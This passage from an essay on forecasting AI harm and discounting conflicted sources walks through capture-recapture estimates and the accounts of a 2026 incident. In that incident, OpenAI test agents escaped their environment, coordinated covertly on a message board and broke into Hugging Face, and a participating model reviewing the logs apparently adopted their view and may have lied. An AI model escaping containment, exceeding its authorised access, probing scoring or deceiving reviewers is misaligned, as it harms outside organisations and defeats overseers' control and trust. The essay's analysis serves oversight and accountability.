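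Before choosing a discount, a reader needs to know how the company could have influenced the result. Without that knowledge, the reader can honestly report only the range. The uncertainty is greater for AI products, because nobody has measured the equivalent of the 1.27 for them.

### Estimating what no tracker recorded

The fourth step is to judge what it means when a single source doesn't report something. When two sources keep lists, a forecaster can use the overlap between them to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If a third are, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

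Suppose one tracker lists 120 incidents of some kind, another lists 90, and 30 appear in both. The second tracker contains a third of its entries in common with the first, so the first has presumably caught a third of all incidents, which implies a total of 360. Chapman's formula corrects a bias that arises with small numbers by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

(120 + 1) × (90 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 354

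The two trackers together list 180 different incidents, so about 174 of the estimated 354 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 270 to 440.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one tracker is no more likely than any other to be in the second, which is false for AI incidents because the trackers rely on the same news. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 100 made national headlines and 900 got little coverage. The first tracker catches 60 from each group, and the second catches 45 from each. On average, they will share 27 of the headline incidents and three of the others. This matches the example, with 120 incidents in the first tracker, 90 in the second and 30 in both, so Chapman's formula still gives 354 when the true total is 1,000.

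Financial ties make this worse. If a company keeps a story out of the newspapers, the incident is missing from both lists, and the estimate of unrecorded incidents doesn't rise. A company that is very good at suppressing stories will therefore appear to have few incidents, recorded or unrecorded.

The estimate can also be too high. If the trackers describe shared incidents so differently that an analyst matches only 25 of the 30, it rises to about 423. It also rises if one tracker specialises in English-language stories and the other in foreign-language ones, because fewer incidents then appear in both.

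The best remedy is a third list that doesn't depend on the news, such as court filings or insurance claims. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 incidents led to lawsuits, regardless of press coverage, and seven of these are in the first tracker. Chapman's formula then gives about 922, which is close to the true total and shows that the earlier estimate was far too low. In practice, lawsuits attract reporters, so the correction would be smaller. No list can include harms that nobody noticed, so the estimate leaves them out.

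A forecaster who can't justify assumptions about the missing incidents can calculate bounds instead. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) includes it among the statistical methods it proposes for incident databases. Suppose 45 of the 180 recorded incidents, or 25%, caused a serious injury. If there were 354 incidents in total, anywhere from none to all of the 174 missing ones could have been serious, so the true share of serious incidents is between 13% and 62%.

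Those bounds are wide, but they separate what the data show from what the forecaster has assumed. Since trackers favour dramatic events, it may be reasonable to assume that missing incidents are no more likely to be serious than recorded ones, which lowers the upper bound to 25%. If the forecaster rejects that assumption, perhaps because companies work hardest to hide the worst injuries, the upper bound stays at 62%. Both pairs of bounds depend on the total of 354 being right. With 1,000 incidents and the same assumption, the share could be as low as 4.5%.

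### Four accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, OpenAI, an outside evaluator and the state of California have each given an account of the incident, and each has something at stake.

Hugging Face made the first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, when it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. It therefore could not have softened the statement to please OpenAI, and admitting a breach was bad for business. Other parts of the statement suited the company. It reported no evidence of tampering with the public models that its customers use, a claim that outsiders could only partly check. It also advised other companies to keep a capable model ready on their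 own computers, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. That advice may be good, but it also favours Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models that people can run themselves.

Five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a special programme for security teams, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's long analysis of the attack. That analysis is therefore not independent of OpenAI in the way the July 16 statement was.

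The news coverage adds fewer independent sources than it seems to. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Delangue on why AI safety needs openness, and the same words appear at the end of OpenAI's own announcement, so readers who saw both might have counted one statement as two sources.

OpenAI's central admission deserves great weight because the company was unlikely to blame itself falsely. The rest of its July 21 statement needs more care. OpenAI (2026) called the event unprecedented and said it involved state-of-the-art capabilities, which admits fault but also makes its product sound powerful. It also said that its own security team had discovered the activity, a claim that outsiders couldn't verify.

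OpenAI's first statement left out several things, including that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI added this on July 28, after outsiders had pressed for more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, asking for "far more details". OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary and may not have known about the accounts a week earlier. Either way, a reader who inferred from the omission that nobody else was affected would have been wrong.

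### What METR could and couldn't see

The most detailed account came from METR, the nonprofit that had also run the trial of coding assistants. In late July OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

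OpenAI controlled much of the investigation's scope. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, although agents had used similar message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

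OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. After OpenAI commented, METR made corrections and some changes to structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no fee, but it analysed the data using about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits had little other use, so the access itself was probably a stronger tie to OpenAI.

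METR acknowledged that tie in a footnote, saying that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. A forecaster can accept those conclusions and still expect milder wording than METR would have used if it had been able to demand the records.

OpenAI expanded METR's access after METR noted gaps in the data in its drafts. It invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and gave it a broader set of transcripts. The team ended with about 1,300. To see how complete they were, it picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check resembles capture-recapture and has a similar weakness,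 since OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the two sources may not be independent.

A less familiar problem was that the team had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

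These limits affect some findings more than others. METR had little reason to invent damaging details about a company that was working alongside it and had the logs, so its account of the message board is strong evidence. METR also disagreed with OpenAI on a substantive point. OpenAI had said the agents went after the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Readers can infer nothing from the report's omission of topics outside the agreed scope.

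Two separate records agree on when the access ended, which is one useful check. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, and METR found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access at that time.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose interests oppose OpenAI's, sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and wants it to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published. Bonta is an elected official and a litigant, so he gains if people believe him. KQED reported that he had also negotiated an agreement with OpenAI over its conversion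 to a for-profit company. That agreement may give him another reason to look vigilant.

The complaint also refers to 1,200 agents on a message board and about 700 in the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) from Headwaters Wire, an AI-assisted news site. These are METR's figures, and the state probably took them from METR's report. If so, the complaint doesn't independently confirm them.

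The new information in California's lawsuit against OpenAI is that the company told state investigators about roughly 80 incidents of lost control during testing. News reports give the number as "over 80", "at least 80" and 80, but all three come from what OpenAI told the state. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), quoting CNBC, adds Bonta's complaint that the company withheld the details needed to evaluate the incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Legal pressure has so far produced a count that the public didn't have, but not the files behind it.

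OpenAI's opponents make mistakes too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype never meant for release, and the break-in happened during internal testing.

| Claim | Separate origins | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's logs | Practically certain |
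| About 700 agents took part | OpenAI's logs, which METR analysed | Very likely, though the exact number is uncertain |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | The same logs, read largely by an OpenAI model | Probable |
| Hugging Face's public models were untouched | Hugging Face | Plausible |
| OpenAI knew of about 80 incidents | OpenAI, through the attorney general | Very likely, by OpenAI's own definition |
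| OpenAI deceived the public about safety | The attorney general's reading of many documents | Unresolved |

The hardest question is whether any of the other incidents was as serious as the Hugging Face attack. On July 28 OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing comparable. Suppose that before that statement a forecaster had put the chance of a comparable break-in at 30%. If there had been none, OpenAI would give this assurance perhaps 95% of the time. If there had been one, it might still do so half the time, because its review was unfinished and it could define severity narrowly. The assurance then lowers the forecaster's estimate to about 18%.

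Those percentages are guesses, and the later disclosure of 80 incidents is a reason to raise the estimate again, by an amount that depends on what OpenAI counted. A rate can't be calculated because OpenAI hasn't said how many test runs the 80 incidents came from, so it makes sense to give only a wide range for the severity.

Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, bought Hugging Face in September for about $13 billion. The purchase could make Hugging Face less willing to criticise OpenAI now, but it is no reason to doubt what Hugging Face published on July 16.

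### Wording a forecasting question

Forecasting platforms will settle most questions about AI harm using sources with conflicts of interest. For example, the answer to "Will OpenAI lose control of an AI agent in 2027?" will in practice be yes only if OpenAI, a victim or a regulator makes such an event public, so it depends on disclosure as well as safety.

The chance that an event happens can be much higher than the chance that a forecasting question about it resolves yes. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the event will happen and, if it does, a 40% chance that the public will learn of it by the deadline, the right forecast for the question as platforms would settle it is 36%. A reader who takes 36% as the chance of the event itself will badly underestimate it. Asking forecasters for both numbers is better, even though nobody can directly score their forecast of the event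 itself.

The incident monitoring framework suggests asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm. A usable version might be "Among AI agents that developers tested between January and March 2027, how many gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, according to court filings, regulators' publications or the developers' own statements dated before January 2028?" The months between March 2027 and January 2028 leave time for late disclosures, such as the count of 80 incidents in July's case, which took four months to emerge.

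The question writer should also settle some details in advance:

- Whether several reports of one attack count once, and whether one attack on three companies counts as one event or three.
- Which copy of a tracker decides the answer. A dated archive protects the question from later relabelling or a change of method.
- What happens if the named source stops publishing. Resolving the question as "no" rewards a company for its silence, so voiding it is usually better.

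The weakest forecasting questions depend on one company's voluntary disclosure, because someone inside the company might influence the answer and could also bet on it. If no other source is available, the question should be explicitly about the disclosure, such as "Will OpenAI publish a count of loss-of-control incidents by June 2027?"

### Checklists from medicine

Researchers who review drug trials have developed the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) for the same problem. Reviewers identify the ties of a trial's funders and investigators and decide whether they raise a notable concern. If they do, the reviewers look harder at how the sponsor's interests could have affected the design, the analysis and the choice of what to publish. TACIT doesn't prescribe a number to subtract, which fits the result of the discount calculation. It is harder to use on an AI company's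 evaluation because, unlike most drug trials, the evaluation seldom has a registered plan that reviewers can compare with the paper.

HealthNewsReview, a US project, graded health news stories against ten criteria from 2006 until its funding ran out at the end of 2018. Several of its criteria apply unchanged to news about AI: whether the story used an independent source and identified conflicts of interest, went beyond the press release, gave the size of the benefit in a meaningful form, and mentioned harms and alternatives. The television reports that alendronate halved hip fractures would have failed the criteria on independent sources and on the size of the benefit.

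A forecaster can run through such a list in a few minutes and catch many bad stories. But the list applies only to published stories. A newspaper that dropped every awkward story about a licensing partner and reported the rest carefully would score very well, so the list can't replace asking where a story came from and what went unreported.

### Does discounting license dismissal?

Anyone who dislikes a finding can usually point to a conflict of interest behind it. A supporter of OpenAI can dismiss Bonta as a politician with a lawsuit, and a critic can dismiss METR because OpenAI chose the dates. A discounting procedure that gives both of them a respectable reason to ignore evidence could do more harm than trusting every source.

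A financial tie can move a report's likelihood ratio towards one, and a report with a ratio of one leaves the reader's estimate unchanged. A company's safety claim is evidence of danger only if the company is more likely to make the claim when the product is dangerous. That is sometimes true, but it needs a separate argument. A tie is also no reason to discount a claim that anyone can check, such as the tobacco industry's valid criticisms of the passive smoking assessment.

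Another protection is to check whether you would apply the same discount if the conclusion were reversed. A critic who would have rejected METR's figure because of the terms of access, had it found that only five agents joined the attack, should explain why the same terms don't matter when the figure is 700. Here the critic could reasonably answer that OpenAI's influence pushes towards smaller numbers. Writing down the two probabilities before reading a report's conclusion makes this kind of favouritism harder.

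The objection is still partly right, because a reader has to choose the probabilities. Two people could read the same company-funded study, make different assumptions about the funding, and reach estimates of 55% and 92%. But they would know that they disagree about how the company picks its products, which they could investigate. The doctors who marked down rigorous and weak trials alike when a drug company had paid for them did not identify a specific assumption to investigate.
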